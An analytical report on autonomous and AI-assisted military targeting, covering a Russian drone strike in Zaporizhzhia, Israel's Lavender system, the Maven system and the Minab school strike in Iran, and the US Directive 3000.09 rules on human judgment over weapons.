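The ministry says that a human still makes the decision to strike. This could mean that a person approves each target, or only that a person sends the drone. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Дрон сам находит и уничтожает цель* (2026), units will decide whether to use the function on a given mission. This would leave the degree of autonomy to the people who know the local situation best but are also under the most pressure to get a hit. They also have little legal guidance. Bondar's 2025 CSIS report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, found that Ukraine had no formal definition of an autonomous weapon and that its soldiers used "autonomous" for any uncrewed system.

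### Operation Spiderweb

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, used drones with last-stage guidance to reach unusually distant targets. Ukraine smuggled the drones into Russia and launched them from truck beds, so they had only a short distance to fly (CNAS, 2025). Operators still chose the target groups, and software kept a drone on course if it lost its signal. According to Just Security, the drones could also identify and prioritise targets using their cameras and detonate on impact without a command.

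Software may therefore have decided which aircraft in a group to hit, much as the Brimstone missiles in Libya divided a column of vehicles among themselves. The commander lost very little understanding of the situation, because the targets were aircraft parked on military airfields, which planners could study long in advance. Few civilian objects there looked like a bomber, and a parked bomber couldn't move away in the seconds after a pilot lost the video feed. Jamming would have defeated a purely remote-controlled attack. The extra autonomy stayed within narrow limits because the place was fixed, the targets were distinctive and a person looked at them shortly before impact.

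### The V2U and drones that select targets

Russia has gone further with the V2U, a fixed-wing drone it began using in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence calls it an autonomous loitering munition, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator, though it is less certain how often it has done so. Antena 3's *Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of a New York Times article, cites Ukrainian air-defence experts who say that tests of self-targeting on the V2U started a few months before May 2026 and that some covered only the last stage. The tests began about a year after the drone's first reported use, so early descriptions may reflect what it was meant to do more than what it did.

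Until recently, specialists doubted that fully autonomous weapons were close to deployment. In March 2025 Bondar told Nover, in *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*, that full autonomy was "really far from actual deployment". More than a dozen developers, drone makers, military insiders and analysts agreed in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, although they thought that each component, from navigation to object recognition, was already available. According to Ukraine, Russia began testing self-targeting software in May 2026 on the Molniya, its cheap, mass-produced fixed-wing drone, in attacks on Zaporizhzhia.

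### The strike of 6 July 2026

The main account of the strike is Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Russian operators programmed a Molniya drone to fly to a particular petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Near the station, the drone's software chose what to hit, most likely propane tanks, which Russia had trained it to recognise.

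The drone did not reach the tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to get around a building near the station. It struck the wall of an apartment building and exploded close to people sheltering there. Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48, died of their injuries.

About six drones flew in the group, according to the region's military governor, the city's air-defence commander and an air-defence crew on duty that day. Officials say none of them transmitted radio signals.

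### What investigators found and what they inferred

Kramer's sources are Ukrainian commanders, drone specialists and the forensic team that examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Several later reports, including Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, relay the Times and add little or no evidence of their own, so their number does not make the finding more certain. The physical evidence supports the conclusion to different degrees:

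| What investigators report | Who vouches for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras, but no antennas for an operator | Ukrainian officials | The drone could have followed a programmed route |
| No radio signals from the group | Ukrainian officials | The same |
| A commercial Nvidia minicomputer | Nvidia, from photographs of two other drones | The computer could have been used only for navigation |
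| Stored pictures of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | These are for navigation, not for choosing a target |
| Code listing the kinds of object to attack | Ukrainian officials | Whether the software had picked an object before the crash |

The two drones that reporters saw had failed to explode in earlier attacks, according to *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Nvidia therefore confirmed the hardware in similar drones, but not the hardware in this one or what its software did.

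Kramer's article acknowledges that a missing antenna proves little by itself, because a drone can follow a programmed route with methods that autopilots have used for decades, but it argues that such a drone would not need an Nvidia computer. The terrain pictures that officials found in the computer weaken this argument. The drone used them to stay on course, and a drone that only compared the ground with stored pictures would also have a use for the computer.

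The code is therefore the decisive evidence. If it included propane tanks as targets, as officials say, Russia had built the drone to look for a class of target. The officials say they could read the code because Russia had not encrypted the module, but no outsider has published a copy. The drone hit a wall on 6 July before reaching the tanks, so it is also an inference that it was heading for them.

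The conclusion is probably right, because the code, the missing antennas and the pattern of attacks in the city all support it. But every witness to the code works for Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Rzeczpospolita reports that Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians, provided the findings hold. Some later reports left out that condition.

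Her claim also covers only Russian drones. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that may have attacked retreating fighters without a data link to their operators. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that they acted autonomously.

### Which decisions people made

Operators had selected the petrol station, so the drone may not have selected anything that matters. The tanks at one particular station could count as a specific target group, which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Kramer says that operators sent the drone to a particular station, while Hindustan Times says that they sent it to an area without designating a target. The two accounts suggest different answers about whether the drone was semi-autonomous.

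Whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what it could have done if it had found no tanks at the station. If its software could then have attacked a propane tank behind a house two streets away, the drone selected its target and was an autonomous weapon. If it could attack only within the station's boundaries, it was more like a missile that picks its own point of impact on a building a person has chosen. No published account describes such a limit.

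People chose the targets, and that choice did the most to endanger civilians. Local air-defence officials say Russia used petrol pumps and propane tanks at filling stations, along with military recruitment centres, as targets for these tests, but they do not know why. A petrol station in a city is a civilian object unless an army is using it, and sending an explosive drone there endangers customers and neighbours whether a person or software steers it. A pilot could have killed more people by hitting the same tanks.

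Autonomy contributed in a narrower way, because without a link nobody could see that the attack had already gone wrong. A pilot with a working video feed would have seen the building in the drone's path and the people beside it, and could have turned away.

### How old the last human look was

Zaporizhzhia lies about 14 km from the front line. At an illustrative speed of 100 km per hour, a drone needs more than eight minutes to fly that far. The table compares this flight with last-stage guidance, for a person walking at 5 km per hour and a car at 50 km per hour.

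| Distance from the target at the last human look | Time until impact | Distance a person can walk | Distance a car can drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 18 seconds | 25 m | 250 m |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 100 m | 1 km |
| 14 km | 8 minutes 24 seconds | 700 m | 7 km |

A petrol station does not move, so the drone can still find it after eight minutes. But most customers who were at the pumps when the drone took off would have left before it arrived, and others would have taken their place. An operator can make a reasonable guess about who will be near the target 18 seconds ahead, but eight minutes ahead can only know how busy such a place usually is at that hour.

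Eight minutes is also a minimum, because Russian crews launch from behind the front and the drone may not fly straight. The operators may have last seen the station in a picture taken days earlier. Russian forces often have reconnaissance drones in the air that could have watched the station live, but with no antenna on the attacking drone, they could not have called off the strike.

Eight minutes is not long for a weapon that searches, since Harpy's commander can face a delay of up to nine hours. Harpy still compares favourably, because an air-defence radar can be identified by its transmissions, while a propane tank can be in any yard.

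### The case for going further

Last-stage guidance helps only at the end of the flight. Pilots still need a working link until they designate the target, and must stay near enough to the front to have one. Jammers can stop the drone on the way, and the signal can reveal where the pilot is. As drones have come to dominate the battlefield, Kramer writes, their pilots have become prime targets. A drone that flies without a link avoids both risks, because it has no signal to jam or trace.

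Euromaidan Press notes that Ukraine is also running out of soldiers and that Russia is struggling to replace its losses. The Ukrainian politician who pressed hardest for autonomy was Mykhailo Fedorov, defence minister for six months until President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed him on 17 July 2026. He told the Times that robots and drones should fight wherever possible to save soldiers' lives, as Herald Business' *Future wars will be fought between AI-powered autonomous drones* reports. He has also compared autonomous weapons to nuclear ones, arguing that the countries that have them will be safe, which reflects a familiar fear of falling behind a rival.

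Supporters also claim that autonomous drones are more precise. This is plausible if the comparison is with artillery shells or unguided bombs, which can't respond to what they are about to hit, and some experts argue that the law should one day require AI in weapons for this reason. But however accurate a drone is, its camera protects bystanders only if the software recognises them and breaks off the attack. Ukrainian officials describe the Zaporizhzhia drone's code as covering objects to attack, and they mention nothing that would have made the drone turn away from people.

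Fedorov said that Ukraine had also tested a fully autonomous system in recent months, against fuel depots and military equipment in Russian-occupied Crimea, and that no civilians had died. If his account is correct, the drones in Crimea were about as autonomous as those in Zaporizhzhia, and the difference lay in where they went and what they looked for. No one outside the two armies has checked his account.

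The strongest example for autonomy is defensive. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor designed to destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception. When dozens arrive together, people on the ground can die while a crew waits for approval. The same reasoning applies to using Patriot against ballistic missiles, and attack drones are even easier to accept as targets because nobody is aboard. Other Ukrainian interceptors need an operator to lock on first, then steer themselves through jamming and bad weather. The Ukrainian commander can therefore compare the two types in the same battle and reserve the more autonomous one for attacks too large for the crews.

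### The case against

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands Zaporizhzhia's air defences, called the drones "a risk for the whole world". His objection comes partly from having to defend a city against them, because an attacker without a radio link is harder to detect and impossible to jam in the usual way. Other Ukrainian commanders object for practical reasons. Some thought Fedorov's idea of a rapid move to uncrewed combat was out of touch with the muddy trenches where their soldiers were fighting.

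The International Committee of the Red Cross opposes weapons that choose whom or what to attack, because the user does not know the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The Zaporizhzhia strike closely fits this description, because the operators knew which station the drone would attack but not which object it would pick, who would be standing there, or that a building was in the way.

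Researchers also point out that a machine-learning system derives its rules from examples, so even its developers can't fully predict how it will respond to a scene unlike those it learned from. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, said that the Zaporizhzhia drone had learned in virtual reality to track objects. A simulated petrol station may lack the awnings, parked vans and neighbouring flats of a real one. More training can reduce such failures, and Ukraine and Russia both collect far more combat footage than a peacetime army can, but armies discover the remaining failures by attacking real places.

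Bondar's doubts have mostly been about how ready the technology is. Her 2025 report found that AI was improving particular functions, such as tracking and navigation, but did not yet make whole weapons autonomous. This fits with her view that the Zaporizhzhia computer is the best proof of Russian experiments. Experimenting over a city with a drone that could not get around a building is evidence that Russia was willing to use the technology before it worked reliably, but it is weak evidence about what a better drone would do.

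Autonomy also makes attacks harder to investigate. A drone without a data link leaves no operator's log or video feed (Small Wars Journal, 2026), so investigators have little evidence of whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible. A drone that guides itself only in the last stage of an attack can have the same airframe, camera and computer as one that chooses its own target. The two then differ only in their software and their operators' conduct, so a rule that allows one and bans the other would be hard to enforce. This complicates the treaty talks in Geneva.

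The Zaporizhzhia investigators were lucky that some drones failed to explode and that the module was unencrypted, and they may not be so lucky again. At the end of September 2026 a jet-powered Russian drone hit a locomotive in the Odesa region and killed two railway workers. Adevărul's *Rusia folosește tot mai mult inteligența artificială în războiul cu drone* reports that Russia has fitted its jet-powered Geran-4 drones with software that recognises and tracks targets. The Ukrainian air force colonel who described the software said that the extent of Russia's use of AI was hard to judge. The report does not establish whether a person had chosen the locomotive as the target.

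## Human approval of machine-generated target lists: Gaza and Iran

In Israel's war in Gaza and the US war with Iran, software helped to pick out targets, and people then launched ordinary bombs and missiles at them, so the weapons were not autonomous by the Pentagon's definition. Both militaries say that a person approves every strike, so officers could look at a target before it was hit, unlike the operators of the Zaporizhzhia drone.

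In both wars, the attacking forces needed many targets quickly. An air force that can strike a thousand targets in a day needs them faster than analysts working by hand can find them. Software speeds up the search, but the people who approve the targets still need time to understand each one.

### The Lavender list in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a machine-learning system, Lavender, to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned from data on known militants to identify people who resembled them.

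One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. The main check was that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women. Hearing a woman on the phone could reveal that a militant had passed it to his wife, but this check would miss a phone passed to his brother or an innocent man whom Lavender had scored too highly.

According to the officers, the army had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand, found that about 90% had links to Hamas, and then let its staff rely on the list. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were on the list by mistake. A link to Hamas is also a looser test than the law sets, since the law protects civilians unless they take a direct part in the fighting.

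One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review the whole list in about 206 hours, or 17 twelve-hour days. A team of 20 spending an hour on each name would need about five months of twelve-hour days. The army did not necessarily review or attack everyone on the list, so both figures are upper limits, but they show how much careful review would have slowed the campaign.

The officers also said that after a target was approved, another system alerted them when the man entered his family home, where he was easier to find. Sometimes the army bombed the house hours later, after he had left, and killed only his family. The army estimated how many civilians were inside from how far the surrounding district had emptied, so a house with ten usual residents in a half-evacuated district counted as five. That estimate would have been too low if the family had taken in refugees. Two officers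 said that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied using artificial intelligence to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it could attack, and said that its analysts had to examine each target independently. Both sides therefore accept that analysts used the system, but they disagree about whether it made predictions and whether the analysts' examination was meaningful.

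Later reporting weakened the first part of the denial. The Guardian found a recording of a 2023 talk in which a data-science chief from Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described using machine learning during fighting in 2021 to find new Hamas members from known ones. He also said that people made the decisions. In December 2024 the New York Times, after interviewing more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that Israel had loosened its limits on civilian deaths and used flawed methods to find targets and estimate who was near them. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed, but said it had followed the law.

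Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But no outside investigator is known to have examined Lavender itself or the record of approvals. The 20-second figure therefore depends on the testimony of officers who had reason to feel guilty about their work and no motive to make it look better than it was.

### Maven and the first day in Iran

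The Maven Smart System, built by the US company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one screen. It classifies possible targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), Maven includes Claude, an AI model from the US company Anthropic, which ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Britain is developing a comparable network, the Digital Targeting Web.

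Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reports that senior US officials said they had relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for the campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Accounts differ on how many targets came from the software. Military Times, citing the Washington Post, says that in the first 24 hours Maven generated hundreds of coordinates and the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. The Decoder says that Maven suggested roughly 1,000. Some of these may also be targets that analysts entered years earlier and Maven only ranked, so the number of suggestions does not show how many targets the software found.

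The Pentagon told Bloomberg in June that a human is "always in the loop" for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is consistent with everything officials have reported about Maven, but it does not establish how much the person approving a strike knew beyond what was on the screen. If a lawyer reads a justification that the software drafted from the same record it used to rank the target, an error in that record will affect both the ranking and the justification.

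### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives two death tolls: Amnesty International's, of 156 people, including 120 children, and Iranian state media's, of at least 168 children and 14 teachers. Most other published counts fall between the two. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reported at least 165 deaths, and Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died.

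President Donald Trump at first claimed without evidence that Iran was responsible for the school strike, according to Reuters' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*. The physical evidence points to the United States. Just Security notes that video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the naval base beside the school on the same day, that fragments match the Tomahawk, and that no other country in the war is known to have Tomahawks. American damage reviews reached the same conclusion within a week, according to three sources in Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*.

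The base belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the base's perimeter, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. The school also had a website and was active on social media, so anyone could have found it.

Most public information about the error comes from unnamed officials. According to Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), they told the New York Times that officers at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Two sources separately told Reuters that outdated intelligence appeared to be involved.

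Years before the war, an analyst noticed that the site had changed. The analyst's note stayed in a separate intelligence tool and never reached the official database that staff used to build the strike list, according to the Straight Arrow News summary of CNN's reporting. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, also names the missed note and the unconnected systems as the main failures that investigators found.

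CNN's sources said the databases carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed review, and that senior commanders approved strikes on the targets in those records anyway. Two of the sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" in the rush to supply targets, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. US officials have neither confirmed nor denied these accusations.

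The school, unlike the ships targeted by the anti-ship Tomahawk, had not moved, and the missile probably hit exactly where its planners intended. But their description of the building was at least ten years out of date. Operators can redirect a Tomahawk in flight, but this helps only if someone has a reason to doubt the target.

### The unreleased investigation

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March and gave it to a general from outside Central Command, who submitted findings in April. A US official told CNN that Central Command then needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. Other sources said the military had not ordered a third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. The official said the investigation was meant to replace that assessment.

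In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but that the administration had still not directly accepted blame. Trump told Fox News that month that he did not think there could be a conclusive report. By mid-October the report had been nearly complete for several months, according to officials quoted in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, and Pentagon leaders intended to withhold it until after the November elections. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force its release.

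### Stale records or software

Gizmodo reports that unnamed officials told the New York Times early on that AI was "unlikely" to have caused the strike and that human error probably had. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew the same conclusion from former military officials. They said the base was probably a deliberate target, meaning one that analysts select in advance, and had been on a list the US military compiled over decades. Maven's image recognition mostly helps with unknown or moving targets. By this account, people had put the wrong building on the list long before the software handled it.

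A Bloomberg article in The Straits Times, however, reports that Pentagon investigators identified flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and over-reliance on artificial intelligence as contributing causes. This comes from Bloomberg's own investigation, since the Pentagon has not published its findings.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because over-reliance is itself human behavior. An outdated record can enter Maven like any other and appear with a priority, a recommended weapon and a legal draft, and a reviewer may check it less carefully than a bare entry in an old database. That would be automation bias, but nobody has shown that it happened at Minab. Interviews with the people involved would be the best evidence, but Central Command has let only a handful of officers see them, according to CNN's sources.

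It seems clear that no machine mistook a picture of the school for a military building. Maven can make that kind of mistake, since Military Times reports that it identifies objects correctly only about 60% of the time, according to Defense Department data. But the school could have been targeted without such an error, because the records already listed it as part of a base. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) holds the department responsible whichever account is right. This view is more useful to a commander, because the remedy for a stale record is to check it, whether it came from a person or a program.

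### Minutes per target

How much checking was possible depends on the number of targets, the number of reviewers and the hours they had:

minutes per target = 60 × reviewers × hours each ÷ (targets × checks per target)

The table uses 1,000 targets, roughly the number the United States reportedly hit in the first 24 hours. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed them or for how long, so the table's figures for both are assumptions.

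| Reviewers and time | One check per target | Two independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people, four 12-hour days | 58 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 20 people, two 12-hour days | 29 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 20 people, one 12-hour day | 14 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 100 people, one 12-hour day | 72 minutes | 36 minutes |

Albergotti's sources say that reviewers look over deliberate targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which matches the one-day and two-day rows. The calculation covers only this final review, not the months or years analysts spent building the list. It also assumes that reviewers do nothing else, so a team of the same size probably had less time than calculated.

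Even seven minutes is 21 times as long as the 20 seconds reported from Gaza. In that time, a reviewer could compare a recent satellite image with an old one and search for the name of the place, and either might have revealed the school. Learning when the building is full takes hours of watching. Lack of time therefore explains why a reviewer might not know how many children were inside at mid-morning, but it is a poor excuse for not knowing that the building was a school.

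Reviewers can also spend more time on the doubtful targets. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 records carried a warning that they were out of date. The team of 20 with four days has 960 hours. If it spends half an hour on each of the other 900 targets, it has 510 hours left, or about five hours for each doubtful one. If CNN's sources are right, commanders had warnings showing which records needed that extra time and disregarded them. If nearly all the records are out of date, this method fails, and the choice is between more reviewers and fewer targets on the first day.

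A second check is worthwhile only if it draws on different information. If 10 of the 1,000 targets are wrong and each reviewer catches 80% of errors, one check leaves an average of two wrong targets, and a second independent check leaves 0.4. But if the errors are in the file and both reviewers read only the file, all ten remain, however long the reviewers take. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado also lacked independent information to check against.

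The Pentagon had also cut most of its staff for preventing civilian harm. Straight Arrow News, citing ProPublica, reports that the administration eliminated about 90% of a programme of some 200 people, and reduced Central Command's team from ten to one before refilling a few posts for the war. These staff would have raised questions about civilians in the target review, and losing those questions may matter more than losing the hours of work.

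### The defence of machine help

Albergotti makes the strongest case for the software. Human analysts missed a school that appeared in Iranian business listings, while a program can search public sources equally thoroughly for every target on a list. It can also compare satellite images pixel by pixel and flag a new wall or entrance. The US military already has such tools, but reviewers normally use them only when they notice something odd. At Minab they may not have noticed anything, so comparing the images automatically for every target would have helped more than comparing them on request. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public maps could flag such anomalies for human review.

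Slow, human targeting has also hit the wrong targets. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin". Crootof lists a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people, and one in August 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Belgrade is the closest parallel to Minab because in both cases a target database was wrong and nobody corrected it in time.

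These cases show that careful people make such errors, but not that software makes fewer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes a 2019 case in which Maven introduced an error. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had overlooked, and the ground commander ordered an attack. A survivor, Barakat, says he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim.

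The software worked as its designers intended and found a vehicle that human observers had missed while concentrating on the compound. Detecting a vehicle is the lowest level of situational awareness. The commander still had to work out who was in it and where it was going, and that task grows as the software finds more vehicles. Shabibi also found no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia, where harm rose after its introduction. The number of strikes that used Maven is still secret, so the rise could have other causes.

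Striking quickly has military value, and slower review would reduce it. On the first day of a war, an air force wants to destroy missile launchers and air-defence radars before they move or fire, and delay can get people on its own side killed. The argument for speed is weaker for a naval base that had been in the same place since at least 2013. Its boats and crews might have left after the first explosions, but the buildings and the record with its warning would still have been there the next day. A commander could have struck the launchers first and taken another day to review the old records.

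Better software alone would not have changed that decision. An automated search of maps and images would have produced another warning about the site, but by CNN's account the commanders already had one.

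## The United States: Directive 3000.09 and the 2026 changes to targeting doctrine

Directive 3000.09, the main US rule on autonomy, applies only to weapons. It covers Patriot and would cover a drone like Harpy if American forces bought one. It probably did not cover the software used by the officers who approved American strikes on Iran, because that software ranks targets but does not fire weapons. The directive is also the source of the US standard for human involvement, "appropriate levels of human judgment."

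The department issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023. An official account, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), reported that the core remained unchanged. Michael Horowitz, who led the revision and co-wrote the experiments on cadets identifying aircraft, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change", according to Inside Defense. The department kept the central standard almost word for word but changed several details, tightening some limits and loosening others.

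| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | The timeframe the commander intends | The timeframe and area the commander intends, plus other constraints |
| Lost radio link | A semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
| Supervised weapons that skip senior review | Those defending crewed bases and platforms, if they do not target people | Also those defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels; equipment targets only |
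| Waiver in urgent need | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

### Judgment before, during or after launch

Both texts require designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department chose the word "judgment" rather than "control". A commander can exercise judgment by studying an area, choosing a weapon and setting its limits, yet have no control over the weapon once it is in the air. Because the standard names commanders as well as operators, the person exercising judgment need not be the one operating the weapon.

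The standard governs how a weapon is designed. A separate clause requires the people who authorize, direct or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and within the law of war and their rules of engagement. A hurried commander who uses a weapon with very little thought therefore breaks the rules, even if the weapon meets the design standard.

According to Just Security, the United States told other governments at the UN in 2016 that it had deliberately left the term flexible because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances. For example, an air defence crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles has to do most of its judging beforehand, while a crew watching a pickup in a town has time to judge at the moment of engagement.

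### Stay within the time and area, or stop

The 2012 text required a weapon to complete its engagements in a timeframe consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it could not, it had to end the engagement or seek more input from a person. In 2023 the Department of Defense extended this requirement to cover the geographic area and other environmental and operational constraints. For weapons that search, the sentence containing this requirement is the most useful in the directive, because it turns the commander's intention into limits that engineers can program and test.

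But the clause does not limit what the commander may intend. Suppose one commander gives a loitering drone half an hour over 4 square km, and another gives the same drone nine hours over 400 square km. Multiplying area by time gives a rough measure of how much can change unseen, and by that measure the second commander accepts 1,800 times as much possible unseen change as the first. Both missions satisfy the clause if the drone stays within its assigned area and time.

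The senior officials who review new autonomous weapons have some grounds for objecting to the larger mission. Since 2023 they have had to verify that a weapon's design and planned use account for risks to things that are not targets. They must judge for themselves how much risk is too much.

The department also softened its claims about testing, training and doctrine. In 2012 it wrote that these would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected against an enemy who adapts, and in 2023 that they would provide "sufficient confidence" of this. The newer wording is more honest, since no test programme can guarantee how a weapon will behave in war, but an official now has to decide how much confidence is sufficient.

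### When the radio link fails

Under the 2012 text, if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform lost communications, for example through jamming, it was not allowed to select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. A Ukrainian-style drone with last-stage guidance would comply, because the pilot designates the target before the video feed cuts out. A drone that looked for another vehicle after losing the first one would break the rule, though the department could still approve it through senior review.

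The 2023 text drops the sentence on lost communications, leaving other provisions to cover that case. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if the department does not intend it to operate autonomously in any mode, so a drone designed to find and attack targets on its own after losing its link still needs approval. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and area must also end it or ask an operator, and without a link it can only end it. But if the weapon can still finish within those limits, the text does not require it to stop just because it has lost the link.

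The change matters most for unplanned behaviour. In 2012 designers had to make sure that a semi-autonomous weapon would not pick a new target when its link failed. Now the department treats doing so by accident as a failure, and developers must reduce the probability and consequences of failures to acceptable levels. According to the glossary, this does not mean reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. That is reasonable as general policy, but links fail all the time on a jammed battlefield, and a tester could check a flat prohibition more easily.

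### Displays and training

Both versions of the directive require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, with feedback on the weapon's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The 2023 text gives the example of a display that makes clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Such a display might have prevented the shot that killed Lieutenant White in 2003 by warning the Patriot director that a ready launcher would fire at once.

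The military services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. They must periodically review training and doctrine so that operators and commanders understand a weapon's limits, including when an enemy interferes with it. This second requirement is demanding because it covers commanders who may never operate the weapon themselves.

The department has formally had these training duties since 2012, but Hawley still found Patriot training too short in 2017. The directive sets no minimum hours or experience for certification, so a service can certify a crew that Hawley would consider unprepared.

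### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the research chief. The department exempts four groups:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
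- supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed platforms from sudden or massed attacks, and target only equipment such as missiles
- supervised weapons that target equipment to protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against equipment

Patriot's automatic mode fits the second group. A drone that searches for radars on its own fits none of the groups, and neither does a weapon that selects people as targets. Both versions of the directive deny an exemption to weapons that target people, but neither bans them.

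The third group, added in 2023, is less restricted than the exemption for crewed platforms, which covers only "time-critical or saturation attacks", when a person has too little time to decide. The department did not repeat that condition for uncrewed vessels and vehicles, so an operator could leave a robot boat's defensive guns in automatic mode even when there are several minutes to identify an approaching vessel and waiting would endanger no one aboard.

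A weapon needs another review if its software, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those approved. This is a sensible rule for machine learning, where an update can change what a weapon recognises without changing the hardware. Theatre commanders must not use or modify a weapon outside its exemption or approval.

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The 2012 text exempted the legal review from this waiver, but the 2023 text does not. A separate paragraph still requires the services to ensure legal reviews, so the lawyers probably keep their role, but under a waiver senior officials might not have to confirm that the legal review is complete. Congress has since legislated on notification of these waivers in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* (AGORA).

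Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense in 2023 that he thought the new procedure was meant as a green light for commanders and project managers. A clear process helps developers, who previously had little idea how to get approval, but it has helped outsiders much less. The Pentagon would not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), so outsiders cannot see what reviewers have accepted as appropriate.

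### The tanks that scatter

Just Security's example of a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive is a good test of these rules. Reconnaissance found the tanks 20 minutes before launch. If the flight takes another 10 minutes and the tanks drive across country at 20 km per hour, any one tank can be up to 10 km from where reconnaissance saw it, somewhere in a circle of about 310 square km. If the commander had limited the drones to a box of 2 km by 2 km, it would cover little more than 1% of that circle.

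The time and area rule solves most of the problem, because drones that find the box empty must stop. It does not settle what a drone should do if it finds a single tank inside the box, since that tank may not be one the commander chose.

The ten tanks should still count as the commander's selected target group after they drive apart only if someone can still tell which tanks they are. If a reconnaissance drone has kept all ten in view, the selection holds. Otherwise, the attacking drones can only look for something that resembles a tank, which is a target class. One could argue that the tanks remain selected however far apart they drive, because otherwise a platoon could escape the definition by spreading out a little. Just Security suggests instead that hunting the tanks individually would arguably break the chain of human judgment.

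| What the drones do | What a person has chosen | Likely category |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back if the formation is gone | That formation | Semi-autonomous |
| Send pictures to an operator, who picks single tanks | Each tank | Semi-autonomous |
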